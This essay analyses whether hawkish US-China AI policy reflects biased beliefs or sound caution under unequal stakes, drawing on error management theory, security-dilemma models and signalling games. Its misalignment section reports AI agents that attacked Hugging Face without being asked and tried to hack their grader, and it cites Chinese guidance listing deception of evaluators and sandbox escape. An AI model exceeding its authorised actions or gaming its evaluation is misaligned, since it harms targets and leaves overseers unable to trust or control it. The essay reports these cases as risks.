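# Is a Hawkish Tilt in AI Policy a Bias or a Rational Response to the Stakes?

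## What is disputed and what the terms mean

Governments competing over advanced artificial intelligence tend to plan for a strong, hostile rival. A hawkish tilt is the tendency to take the more threatening view of a rival's strength or aims, and to prefer competitive measures to cooperative ones. Some researchers consider this a systematic error of judgment, while others consider it sensible caution because a government that trusts the wrong rival once may never catch up. The dispute is mainly about the United States and China, and covers both what officials believe and what they do.

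A government whose companies lead in AI might consider an agreement with its main rival under which both would slow work on frontier models (the most capable systems of the day) while safety research catches up. It would not know whether the rival would keep its word. It could choose restraint, which means slowing or limiting its own AI development in the hope that the rival does the same, or racing, which means speeding up its own development to stay ahead or catch up.

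Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He set out three steps towards a slower pace: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, for which he singled out verification as a challenge. The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. They plan a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents and expect to exchange methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that they also agree that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI.

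Verification is hard because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. The New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which outlawed tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. A slowdown in AI would have to cover activity that is similarly hard to detect.

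### Four outcomes and two errors

Suppose the rival is either honest and would keep to the slowdown if the other side did, or hostile and would race in secret.

| | Honest rival | Hostile rival |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Both sides slow down and gain time for safety research | Exploitation: the rival races alone and gains a lasting advantage |
| Racing | Both sides lose a slowdown that would have held | Both sides race, and neither profits from the other's trust |

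A government that races against an honest rival has acted on a false alarm, mistaking that rival for a threat. A government that shows restraint towards a hostile rival has missed a threat. Correctly identifying a hostile rival prevents exploitation, but both sides still face whatever dangers a race brings.

"Hostile" here describes a rival's conduct, not its motive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to hold back. Both benefit if both comply, but a country that holds back alone is exposed, and each could still gain by advancing in secret. Racing by both countries is also an equilibrium, since neither does better by stopping alone. A rival might therefore cheat out of fear as readily as out of a desire to dominate.

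Two governments can end up racing without either being wrong about the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) distinguish situations that can look identical to an outsider in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In the situation they call Trust, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing while the other races on. In Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome because each state fears the other's head start more than it fears catastrophe. A race in a Trust situation may well rest on a mistake about the other side's plans, whereas a race in Preemption requires no such mistake.

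### Strength and intentions

Whether the rival would cheat depends on its intentions, but how much it would gain, and how soon, depends on its capability. Gan's worked example illustrates how much the estimate of capability matters, though its numbers are assumptions, not measurements. The rival starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from ideas that leak out of the leading country. If the leader halts, the rival runs out of leaked ideas as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, the same rival would need 4.4 months. A government that wrongly assumed its rival had equal computing power would therefore think it had just over a third of the time it really had to notice cheating and respond.

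The two estimates rest on different kinds of evidence. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, judges that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Researchers can check the first half of that judgment by testing models and counting chips. The second half is about what Chinese leaders think, where the evidence is more ambiguous. A Chinese standards committee has published guidance whose list of risks includes AI systems improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and breaking out of test environments, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Someone inclined to trust Beijing can take this as a sign of shared worry, while a sceptic can answer that it is only guidance and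 gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right to watch a model in training. Neither reading affects the estimate of how many months behind Chinese developers are.

The two estimates can also be wrong in opposite directions. An official may overrate a rival's hostility but underrate its strength, and then favour racing because the race looks easy to win. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, include this sort of overconfidence among the biases that favour hawks. So the complaint that a government "overrates the threat" is incomplete unless the critic says which estimate is too high.

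### Biased beliefs and cautious choices

Kahneman and Renshon define a bias as an error of estimation that is more likely in one direction than in the other. An analyst who overrates rivals half the time and underrates them the other half is inaccurate but not biased. A biased belief about a rival is therefore an estimate that errs in one direction more often than the evidence warrants. A cautious choice is an action that guards against the more harmful error while the estimate behind it stays accurate.

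Suppose a government is considering an AI slowdown, and the evidence supports a one-in-five chance that the rival would cheat. Two advisers both recommend racing. The first puts the chance of cheating at one in five but argues that exploitation would be permanent, while the second puts it at four in five and argues that cheating is likely. Only the second adviser has a biased belief. The first is relying on a threshold probability, which is the chance of cheating above which racing has the lower expected loss. That threshold falls as the harm from exploitation rises.

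Where no objective measure exists, Kahneman and Renshon decide whether an estimate is biased by comparing it with the judgment of a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer. This standard is reasonable for psychologists but hard to apply to AI policy, because most of the people who know enough to judge work for one of the governments or companies concerned.

### Speeding up and holding the rival back

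Hawkish AI policy takes two forms that people often treat as one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes an American policy that combines them, promoting US companies in their pursuit of advanced AI and slowing China's progress through export controls, which began on a large scale in October 2022. These controls stop firms from selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to Chinese buyers. Testifying to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, Chhabra (2025) called access to those chips and machines the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Washington tightened its restrictions again in November 2026, days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

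Racing here means only trying to speed up one's own development, so a government could restrain its own companies while hindering its rival. Amodei wants something like this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he backs chip controls and stronger protection against the theft of models. In Gan's model, cutting the rival's own research or the flow of ideas to it gives a leader more room to pause, because the rival needs longer to catch up. The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once. The objection has some force, since a government that has just lost its chip supply may doubt that the other side wants a fair bargain. This is one form of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another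 feel less safe and respond in kind.

Hindering a rival does not require a government to hurry its own developers. Racing does, and the hurry has a cost of its own.

### Misalignment risk

Misalignment risk is the chance that an advanced AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and cannot correct, with catastrophic results. The risk arises because developers train a modern AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. In training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on examples and tests. The model can come to score well in ways its developers did not intend, and they have only a limited ability to look inside and find out. In a small-scale example from July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,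 during a security exercise. Amodei points out that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and that they also tried to hack the software that was grading them. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he fears a more capable swarm with the same faults. Roussel and colleagues stress that a loss of control threatens the developer and its rival alike, so winning the race offers no protection from it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Hurry plausibly makes each of these worse. Added misalignment risk is the part of the risk that exists only because one's own side races.

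### The two claims

The case for calling the tilt a bias is that people and institutions overrate threats. Kahneman and Renshon argue that common habits of judgment make hawkish arguments more persuasive than they should be. Institutions may add to this, because officials can expect more blame for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm.

The case for caution is that overrating a rival does less harm than underrating it when exploitation cannot be undone. A government can act on this argument without holding an inflated belief, since it can think a threat unlikely and still prepare for it. American officials describe the potential loss in drastic terms. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China's getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The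 AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote Vice President Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. But these officials describe the size of a loss without giving its probability, so their remarks do not help much in telling an inflated estimate from an accurate one.

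The law professors Arbel and Tokson dispute a different part of the argument for caution, because they doubt that the loss would last. They argue that AI development has no end point and that knowledge leaks. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a step-by-step reasoning model four months after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. If a lead soon disappears, exploitation is reversible, and the case for racing weakens even for a government that judges its rival accurately. They allow that AI systems able to improve themselves might make a lead durable, though they expect diminishing returns. Four months later Amodei wrote that such self-improvement had begun across the industry. It is still unclear whether it will compound into a permanent advantage, and much of the case for caution depends on whether it does.

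A government whose bias leads it to overestimate a danger may still be right to act cautiously, because the stakes would have justified caution anyway. Kahneman and Renshon accept that a biased argument may turn out to be right, and give the example of Europe in the 1930s, when politicians would have done well to be more suspicious of Hitler's character.

### Why the policy alone cannot settle it

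A record of hawkish decisions is much weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Suppose a government faces ten rivals, one of them hostile, and cannot tell which. Count the harm from a false alarm as 1 and the harm from exploitation as 20, and leave aside the harm from a race that would have happened anyway. Restraint towards all ten would then cause a total harm of 20, compared with 9 for racing against all ten. A government with accurate beliefs would therefore race every time. Nine of its ten decisions would be false alarms, the same record that a government convinced all ten rivals were hostile would leave.

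A single case does not help either. Kahneman and Renshon concede that nobody can prove that a bias was at fault in any given decision, and they warn that hindsight makes past leaders look more foolish than they were. Public statements are also hard to interpret because a speaker can exaggerate a threat on purpose. Arbel and Tokson suspect that talk of a race gives some developers a convenient excuse for neglecting safety. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and gives export controls part of the credit for their lead in computing power. It would also gain commercially if Chinese competitors fell behind. That interest makes its argument a poor guide to what anyone privately believes, though it does not make the argument wrong.

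Probabilities that officials put on record before the outcome was known would be better evidence. An observer could check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. If the second adviser is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred rivals he or she gives an 80% chance of cheating will cheat. If only twenty do, the belief was biased, whatever the stakes.

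Another test is to change the stakes. Suppose the two advisers are offered a minor agreement under which cheating would hurt their side about as much as honest cooperation would help it. The first adviser, who expects cheating one time in five, should accept, while the second, who expects it four times in five, should still refuse. Real agreements seldom provide such a clear test. The United States has accepted a channel for reporting AI incidents while President Trump resists new limits on AI development. A cautious government with accurate beliefs might behave this way, but the channel demands so little that a government that badly overestimates the threat from China might have accepted it too.

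## When unequal stakes justify acting on an unlikely threat

A government can sensibly race against a rival it thinks is probably honest. The probability of hostility needed to justify racing depends on how bad each outcome would be.

Suppose that racing leads to a loss of 10 whether the rival is honest or hostile, while restraint leads to no loss if the rival is honest and a loss of 90 if the rival is hostile and exploits it. Only the proportions between these numbers matter. If q is the probability that the rival is hostile, the expected loss from restraint (the average over many such decisions) is 90q. Racing has the lower expected loss when 90q exceeds 10, so the threshold probability is one-ninth, or about 11%.

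An official who correctly estimates q at 20%, like the first of the two advisers described earlier, faces an expected loss of 18 from restraint and 10 from racing. That official should race and is not biased, though four in five of the races will be responses to false alarms.

Comparing the losses from the two errors gives the same threshold by a more general method. A false alarm wastes 10, because restraint would have lost nothing. A missed threat loses 90, but racing against a hostile rival would have lost 10 anyway, so the error adds 80. Missing a threat is therefore eight times as bad as raising a false alarm. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) derives a general rule. If one error is z times as bad as the other, a government that always picks the option with the lower expected loss will act when the probability of a threat exceeds 1/(1 + z). With z at 8,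 that threshold is again one-ninth.

As the harms of the two errors become more unequal, the threshold falls quickly at first and then slowly. It is 50% when the errors are equally harmful, 20% when one does four times as much harm as the other, and just under 5% when it does twenty times as much. So a fairly modest inequality can justify acting on a threat that probably does not exist. A critic may think that officials exaggerate the harm of exploitation and still have to accept their policy. If that harm were 60 instead of 90, the threshold would rise only to 17%, and the official whose estimate is 20% should still race. For very unlikely threats, the size of the harm becomes decisive. An estimate of 1.5% justifies racing if the harm of exploitation is 1,000, but not if it is 500.

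Real governments do not always pick the better option, especially when the two are close. McKay and Efferson allow for this by making the choice partly random, with the better option more likely to be chosen the larger its advantage. In one illustration, one error is eight times as bad as the other. With their settings, the decision maker avoids the worse error nine times out of ten only when it thinks the threat is at least about 19% likely, rather than the 11% at which the two options are equally good. A government that hesitates at 15% has therefore not necessarily misjudged its rival or the stakes.

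### Counting the stakes twice

If the evidence supports an estimate of only 5%, restraint has an expected loss of 4.5, against 10 for racing. Restraint is then the right choice, even though exploitation would be as bad as before. A nervous official might raise the estimate to 20% "to be safe". The expected loss from restraint then appears to be 18, so the government races, accepting a loss of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 4.5. Over a hundred such decisions, five of them involving hostile rivals, losses would total 450 under restraint and 1,000 under racing.

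The official has counted the stakes twice. The figure of 90 already includes the severity of exploitation, and the official also raised the probability because the outcome would be terrible.

Padding of this kind can never improve the decision. If the official raises an estimate from 15% to 40%, the government races, as it would have anyway. If the official raises it from 2% to 8%, the government still shows restraint. The padding changes the policy only when it lifts an estimate from below the threshold to above it, and then the government races when restraint was the better choice.

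This argument assumes that the costs are right and that the original estimate was the best reading of the evidence, which it sometimes is not. An intelligence agency that counts only proven violations will underestimate how likely a rival is to cheat if the rival hides its violations well, and an official who raises the agency's figure for that reason is correcting it. The damage that cheating would do is a reason to raise the figure only if it also gives the rival a stronger motive to cheat.

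Padding is also hard to undo once other people start using the number. An adviser who does not know that the 20% is already padded may add a further margin. Colleagues may then use the figure for an agreement with different stakes, where the original worry about exploitation does not apply.

### Snakes, smoke alarms and hostile states

Some psychologists nevertheless argue that a tendency to overrate threats can be useful. Under their account, called error management theory, the two ways of being wrong about a threat seldom do equal harm. If one error did more harm than the other throughout human evolution, natural selection should have favoured people who tended to make the less harmful one.

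Haselton and Nettle's *The Paranoid Optimist* presents the standard example, an animal that has to tell snakes from sticks. It assumes that one object in ten is a snake, that fleeing from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy, and that ignoring a snake can do up to 50 times as much harm. At 50 times, the animal does best to flee even when what it sees is more than five times as likely to come from a stick as from a snake. Because sticks are also more common, the chance that the object is a snake is then only about 2%, the same figure the threshold formula gives for a harm ratio of 50.

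The same arithmetic shows how much a suspicious sign should count against a rival government. To lift the estimate that the rival is hostile from 5% to over the 11% threshold, new evidence must be about 2.4 times as likely to come from a hostile rival as from an honest one. A large new data centre would hardly qualify, because an honest rival would build one too. A leaked order to hide a training run from inspectors probably would qualify. An observer who asks only whether a sign fits a hostile rival will overlook how likely an honest rival is to produce it.

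Engineers use the logic of error management on purpose. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues point out in *The evolution of error* that manufacturers set smoke alarms to go off too often, because the sensor can't always tell burnt toast from a house fire and a missed fire is far worse than a false alarm. Setting this low threshold is a cautious choice in the sense used here, since it doesn't require manufacturers to believe that fires are common.

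It is harder to say whether people work like smoke alarms or hold skewed beliefs. Haselton and Nettle argue that for early humans, missing another group's aggressive intentions was dangerous, while suspecting a harmless outsider did little harm. They cite experiments in which darkness strengthened stereotypes of other ethnic groups as violent but had little effect on other unflattering stereotypes, such as laziness. In another study they cite, frightening film clips led the mostly white participants to see more anger in neutral male faces, especially those of Black and Arab men. These results suggest that fear can change what people perceive as well as what they do. But they concern quick reactions to strangers, which are very different from an estimate of Chinese policy that a team of analysts prepares over months.

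The theory also fits a very wide range of biases. Haselton and Nettle use it to explain why people are fearful about outside dangers and overoptimistic about what their own efforts can achieve. Johnson and colleagues suggest that most, perhaps all, psychological biases fit the same logic. It would also fit officials who overrate both a rival's hostility and their own chance of winning a race, though only the first error looks like caution. Fitting the theory does not show that a bias helps anyone now.

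The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already applied the smoke-alarm argument to states in *Social Psychology and World Politics* (1998). He discusses the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's conduct by their character even when their situation would explain it just as well. This habit worsens the security dilemma because it makes defensive moves look like proof of aggression. Supporters of deterrence, he notes, might reply that a low bar for seeing hostile intent may be adaptive, because it produces more false alarms but fewer missed threats.

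Johnson and colleagues list Tetlock as concluding that overestimating another state's aggression is a better error than underestimating it. Tetlock's own claim is more careful. He writes that a balanced judgment depends on how likely each error is and how much one values avoiding it. He also notes that the same mental habits can dampen or inflame conflicts, depending on the circumstances. His argument shows that anyone who calls suspicion an error has to justify the label, which is a weaker claim than saying suspicion is usually wise.

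Realists hold that states must look after their own safety because no higher authority will. Goldgeier and Tetlock (2001), in *Psychology and International Relations Theory*, separate two replies that realists might give to the charge that governments see too much hostility. One is that most states really are expansionist. The other is that missing a threat does so much more harm than a false alarm that it is worth accepting many false alarms. The first reply means that q is high, which history could show to be wrong. The second means that the threshold is low, and it would hold even if most states were peaceful. A government that switches replies whenever a critic challenges it is hard to hold to either one.

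Their example is the first Bush administration's response to Mikhail Gorbachev. It announced a "strategic pause" in 1989, and many officials were slow to accept that Soviet policy had changed fundamentally. Realists, they suggest, would defend the delay by pointing to the severe penalty for being wrong. That penalty could justify waiting to make concessions even if the administration thought Gorbachev was probably sincere, but it could not justify being slow to recognise that he was. Some of the officials had also lived through the failed détente of the 1970s. Unlike the severity of the penalty, that experience was evidence, though imperfect, about how Soviet leaders behaved, so it could properly affect what the officials believed.

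### Whether caution requires a biased belief

McKay and Efferson think error management theory blurs this distinction because Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. On that definition, an animal that flees from every stick "believes" each one is a snake, however unlikely it thinks that is. The theory is then only the claim that people should guard against the more harmful error, which already followed from ordinary expected-cost reasoning.

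A person with accurate beliefs can act in ways that look absurd. McKay and Efferson imagine a film star for whom missing a romance is so much worse than being rejected that he will approach a woman if he has at least a 1% chance of success. If he correctly believes that 2% of women would welcome him, he approaches every woman and is rejected 98% of the time.

Their extended model shows why actions alone reveal so little about beliefs. It separates how likely the dangerous situation is, how much worse one error would be than the other, and how likely it is that one would be worse at all. An increase in any of these makes the decision maker more likely to guard against the worse error, and can outweigh a decrease in another. A government might therefore underestimate a rival's hostility and still race because it is confident that it could not regain a lost lead.

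Experiments can run into the same difficulty. In one that McKay and Efferson examine, people searched for items such as fruit on a computer and kept guessing that finds would come in streaks, though the sequence was as random as coin tosses. Those guesses don't establish that they held a false belief. No way of guessing a coin toss works better than any other, so someone who knew the sequence was random could have guessed the same way and done just as well. To detect a false belief, an experimenter must make it lead to worse choices than an accurate one. Efferson, McKay and Fehr later ran an experiment on how unequal costs affect choices.

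On McKay and Efferson's reading, the claim that a biased *belief* can be useful would be new. It can be, but only if something prevents accurate updating, meaning the revision of a belief by the right amount as evidence arrives. They use the example of judging when an approaching object will reach you. It is best to estimate the time accurately and get ready a little early. If the brain cannot estimate accurately, an estimate that errs early is better than one that errs late, but it is still only second best.

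Evolution may have produced a second-best solution for several reasons. As Johnson and colleagues explain, people cannot track all the relevant probabilities and costs, and a skewed perception may have allowed faster reactions or taken less machinery to build. Natural selection also works through small improvements, so it cannot reach a better design if the steps along the way would leave the organism worse off.

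### Whether governments are so constrained

Most of these limits do not apply to a government deciding whether to slow down AI development. It has analysts and usually months to think. Evolution may have been unable to adjust beliefs and decisions separately, but a government can write down its estimate of the rival's intentions apart from its view of the consequences, and decide to act at 11% without changing the estimate.

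This holds even when information is poor, because McKay and Efferson judge a belief against the best conclusion from the available evidence, not against the truth. Thin evidence about what Chinese leaders intend may leave a government very unsure of its 20% estimate, but uncertainty alone is no reason to raise the estimate to 40%.

Crises offer a better case for the constraint. Tetlock describes policymakers who have to handle too much inconsistent information in too little time. He also describes laboratory studies in which severe stress makes people fall back on simple rules and old solutions. A government that has just learned of a possible secret breakthrough might be in that position. But stress does not always have this effect. Israeli leaders weighed many options and stayed open to new information during the 1967 Middle East crisis and the Entebbe hostage crisis. Governments can also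 prepare by agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger a response.

Slow feedback is a more lasting problem. Tetlock argues that people correct their beliefs sooner in currency markets than in nuclear deterrence, where nobody knows what lesson to draw from a war that did not happen. AI rivalry resembles deterrence in this respect. If a government races and its rival does nothing alarming, supporters can credit the race and critics can say there was never a threat.

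Goldgeier and Tetlock would expect the fewest such errors when advisers with conflicting views argue before leaders commit themselves, those leaders answer to democratic institutions, critical information is easy to get, and mistakes bring quick and public punishment. A government could arrange the debate for AI policy, but it cannot make the information easy to get or the punishment quick. This is a good reason to expect biased beliefs about rivals to survive inside governments, but it is no reason to think those beliefs do any good there.

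Goldgeier and Tetlock note that decision makers sometimes treat small chances of failure as if they were zero. If an analyst reports 15% to such a leader, the government may hold back when it should race, and the analyst may be tempted to report 50% next time. But in other circumstances decision makers give small chances too much weight. The analyst may not know which kind of leader will read the report, and an inflated figure would make that second error worse. Explaining that the government should act once the probability reaches 11% would help either kind of leader without misleading anyone.

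### What irreversibility adds

The argument so far depends mostly on the loss of 90, which is large mainly because exploitation is assumed to last. Suppose the harm is 9 a year and the government plans ten years ahead. If the harm lasts all ten years, the loss is 90. If the lead disappears after two years, as Arbel and Tokson's scepticism about lasting leads would suggest, the loss is 18. The threshold for racing then rises above 50%, and the official who thinks the threat is 20% likely should choose restraint. The table gives two cases in between, with the loss from racing held at 10.

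| Assumption about exploitation | Expected harm if the rival is hostile | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts ten years | 90 | 11% |
| It is equally likely to last ten years or two | 54 | 19% |
| It lasts ten years, but inspectors have an even chance of catching it early and holding the loss to 10 | 50 | 20% |
| It lasts two years | 18 | 56% |

The rival's honesty is the same in every case, but an official with an accurate estimate of 20% should race in the first two, could race or show restraint in the one with inspectors, and should show restraint in the last.

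Some choices can't be reversed, so a government should also give weight to whether an option lets it change course when it learns more. An agreement to show restraint is less risky if the government can withdraw from it soon enough to matter. If more evidence is on its way, a short delay may be better than either racing or signing an agreement. The most favourable reading of the 1989 pause is that it was a delay of this kind.

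These effects all belong in the estimate of harm. If an official rates the harm of exploitation at 90 because it would last, and then demands even less evidence of hostility because it would be irreversible, the official has counted the same fact twice.

Some people would rather ignore probabilities when a loss cannot be undone. Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, a government should act against a grave danger even without proof that the danger is real. A government that applied this principle to a rival would race. In the example, the worst result of restraint is a loss of 90 and the worst result of racing is a loss of 10, so a government that considers only worst cases will race whether the chance of hostility is one in five or one in a million.

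The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle gives no guidance when every option, including doing nothing, carries a grave risk, because it would forbid them all. In his view, the principle seems to offer advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. His objection applies to the example above, which assumes that the loss from racing is only 10. In reality, racing might provoke an honest rival or lead developers to release a system that nobody can control. An advocate of restraint can cite the principle against those dangers as readily as a hawk can cite it against exploitation.

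Tetlock recommends that scholars judging one another's evidence ask whether they would accept the same standard of proof for a claim that suited their political opponents. A similar test helps here. An official who would race on a 5% chance of permanent exploitation should be willing to hold back on a 5% chance that racing would cause an equally permanent disaster. Once the government considers both dangers, it must again compare probabilities and losses, and small changes can alter the result. If the loss from racing were 20 instead of 10, the threshold would double to 22%, and an official who accurately estimates a 20% chance that the rival is hostile should no longer race.

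## How a false alarm can change the rival's behaviour

A government that races against an honest rival may turn it into a competitor, because the rival sees the new data centres, cannot be sure what they are for, and speeds up too. The smoke-alarm argument leaves out this effect because it assumes that the danger is either there or not there before anyone reacts, as when burnt toast sets off an alarm.

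This is the security dilemma applied to AI. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Robert Jervis (2001) traces the dilemma to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. A state that is sure of its rival's good intentions today cannot be sure of them in ten years, and it cannot guarantee its own future intentions either. So it arms, and other states come to see it as hostile.

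One of Jervis's examples is the Soviet army in Europe. He sees no reason to believe that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated an unprovoked, all-out attack after 1950. But they kept a larger force there than they needed and organised it for an offensive, so Western leaders had to assume the worst. The United States responded with larger nuclear forces and more ways to use them, which in turn threatened the Soviet Union.

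### Adding provocation to the example

In the earlier example, racing led to a loss of 10 against any rival. Restraint led to a loss of 90 against a hostile rival, which would exploit it, and no loss against an honest one. If the expense and danger of open competition add 40 to the loss whenever both sides race, racing against a hostile rival leads to a loss of 50. Racing against an honest rival leads to a loss of 10 if the rival does not react and 50 if it responds by racing too. The losses from restraint stay the same.

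If racing never provokes an honest rival, and q is again the probability that the rival is hostile, the expected loss from racing is 10(1 − q) + 50q, or 10 + 40q. The expected loss from restraint is 90q. The two are equal when 50q = 10, so the threshold probability is 20%. It was 11% when the loss from racing was 10 whether or not the rival was hostile.

If racing provokes an honest rival half the time, the average loss from racing against such a rival is 30. The expected loss from racing is then 30(1 − q) + 50q, or 30 + 20q. This equals 90q when q = 3/7, so the threshold is about 43%.

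| Chance that racing provokes an honest rival | Average loss from a false alarm | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20% |
| 25% | 20 | 33% |
| 50% | 30 | 43% |
| 75% | 40 | 50% |
| 100% | 50 | 56% |

Missing a threat adds 40 to the loss in every row, because being exploited loses 90 and racing the same rival would have lost 50. Once a false alarm has more than a 75% chance of provoking the rival, it does more harm than a missed threat, and the logic of the smoke alarm favours trusting the rival.

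An official can therefore judge the rival's aims correctly and still choose badly. If the chance of hostility is 25% and racing provokes honest rivals half the time, restraint has an expected loss of 22.5 and racing one of 35. An official who accepts the 25% but thinks racing would never provoke an honest rival puts the loss from racing at 20, and so races. That official has misjudged the rival's reaction rather than its strength or intentions. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) counts this kind of misjudgment as a misperception too. Officials who regularly underestimate how much their own policy alarms others have a biased belief, even if their view of the rival's aims is accurate.

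Provoking rivals also makes such a bias harder to detect. Suppose a government races against a hundred rivals, of which twenty are hostile. If half of the other eighty start racing in response, sixty rivals end up racing. An official who had said that 60% were hostile would then appear very well calibrated, though only 20% were. To score the forecast fairly, an observer would need to know how many of the sixty would have raced if left alone.

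A state may race out of fear or ambition, and its conduct seldom shows which, so Jervis looks to the archives instead. If fear drove both sides, their private papers should show that each saw its own measures as defensive and welcomed steps that would stabilise the situation. He expects disagreement even then, since historians still disagree about whether the First World War was such a case.

### When firmness works and when it backfires

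The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises two opposite ways of misjudging a rival's reaction, which Jervis described in 1976. In the spiral model, a state punishes or threatens another, expecting this to improve its behaviour. The target becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, the first state decides that it was too mild, and two countries with minor differences end up in a serious confrontation. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, also expecting better behaviour. The other side concludes that pressure works, demands more, and may ignore a later serious warning.

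Both things happen. The Soviet army's posture in Europe fits the spiral model. The Korean War fits the deterrence model better, since Jervis concludes that Stalin authorised the North's invasion in 1950 only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. The handout's conditions for choosing between firmness and conciliation are as follows:

- Firmness is safest against a state that has large undeclared aims and knows it. Such a state assumes that others have guessed its aims and treats concessions as weakness. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that sincerely thinks of itself as the injured party.
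- Giving way to a claim that the other side itself considers illegitimate invites further claims. Giving way to a legitimate one sets a narrower precedent.
- A strong state is more likely than a weak one to think that its threats produced the concession.
- Concessions are more dangerous when they add to the other side's power, because it can then take things that used to be out of reach.

Two of these conditions favour firmness on AI, because China is strong and conceding it time to catch up would add to its power. But Chinese leaders presumably think it legitimate to want advanced AI, and if their aims are mainly defensive, pressure is likely to make them try harder to get it.

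To include deterrence in the example, suppose racing still provokes half of honest rivals but also persuades half of hostile ones to give up. Racing then loses 30 on average against either kind, and the threshold falls from 43% to 33%. A hawk who expects firmness to work is claiming that racing deters hostile rivals, and needs evidence for that.

Some rivals are both greedy and insecure, and Glaser (1992) argues in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that Jervis's models overlook them. Firmness may restrain such a state's ambitions while making it more afraid. Glaser also notes that a policy can change a rival's behaviour by shifting the balance of power inside its government, even if no leader changes their mind. American racing might, for example, strengthen the officials in Beijing who already wanted to race.

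A spiral can also develop without anyone making a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera separates tragic spirals from blunders. In a tragic spiral, a state knows that its measures threaten others and will provoke a hostile response, but sees no other way to be safe. Blunders come from false beliefs. A state may wrongly expect others to give in to threats, or may not realise that it is a threat itself. As American troops approached the Yalu river in 1950, for instance, the United States did not realise that China considered it vital to keep them far from its border. Only blunders are evidence of bias, and better information would prevent them but do little to prevent tragic spirals.

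Jervis calls the hardest cases "deep" security dilemmas. In these, both sides would give up any chance of expansion in return for safety, but something prevents mutual safety, such as new technology or a belief that only the stronger side is safe. He thinks the nuclear competition eased only when American and Soviet leaders gave up hope of superiority in exchange for arrangements that also denied it to the other side. This is a difficulty for Amodei's proposal, which requires that a slowdown not let China overtake. Chinese leaders could accept that condition only if they felt secure in second place.

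### Testing a rival with small risks

Offensive realists think that states can almost never be confident about one another's intentions, and conclude that a state has to plan for the worst. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that a state can instead send a costly signal, a cooperative act that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

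*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents Kydd's model as a two-round game. In each round, two states choose at the same time whether to cooperate or compete. If both compete, each gets 0, and a state that cooperates alone gets −1. An honest state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other's cooperation. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Each state knows its own type but not the other's.

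If each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is honest, then in a single round an honest state can expect 2 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅔ = 0 from cooperating and ⅓ from competing, so it competes. An honest rival reasons the same way, so two honest states end up competing.

An earlier round with different stakes can solve this. Let s be the size of the first round relative to the second. A hostile state that pretends to be honest in the first round gives up s, whichever kind of rival it faces. In return it gets a one-in-three chance of exploiting a trusting partner in the second round, which is worth 2. Pretending therefore leaves it worse off if s is above ⅔. An honest state that cooperates in the first round gains s if its rival is honest and loses s if its rival is hostile, an expected loss of s/3. It also gets a one-in-three chance of full cooperation in the second round, worth 2,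 so it will cooperate if s is below 2. When s is between ⅔ and 2, honest states cooperate, hostile ones compete, and each side learns which kind of rival it faces.

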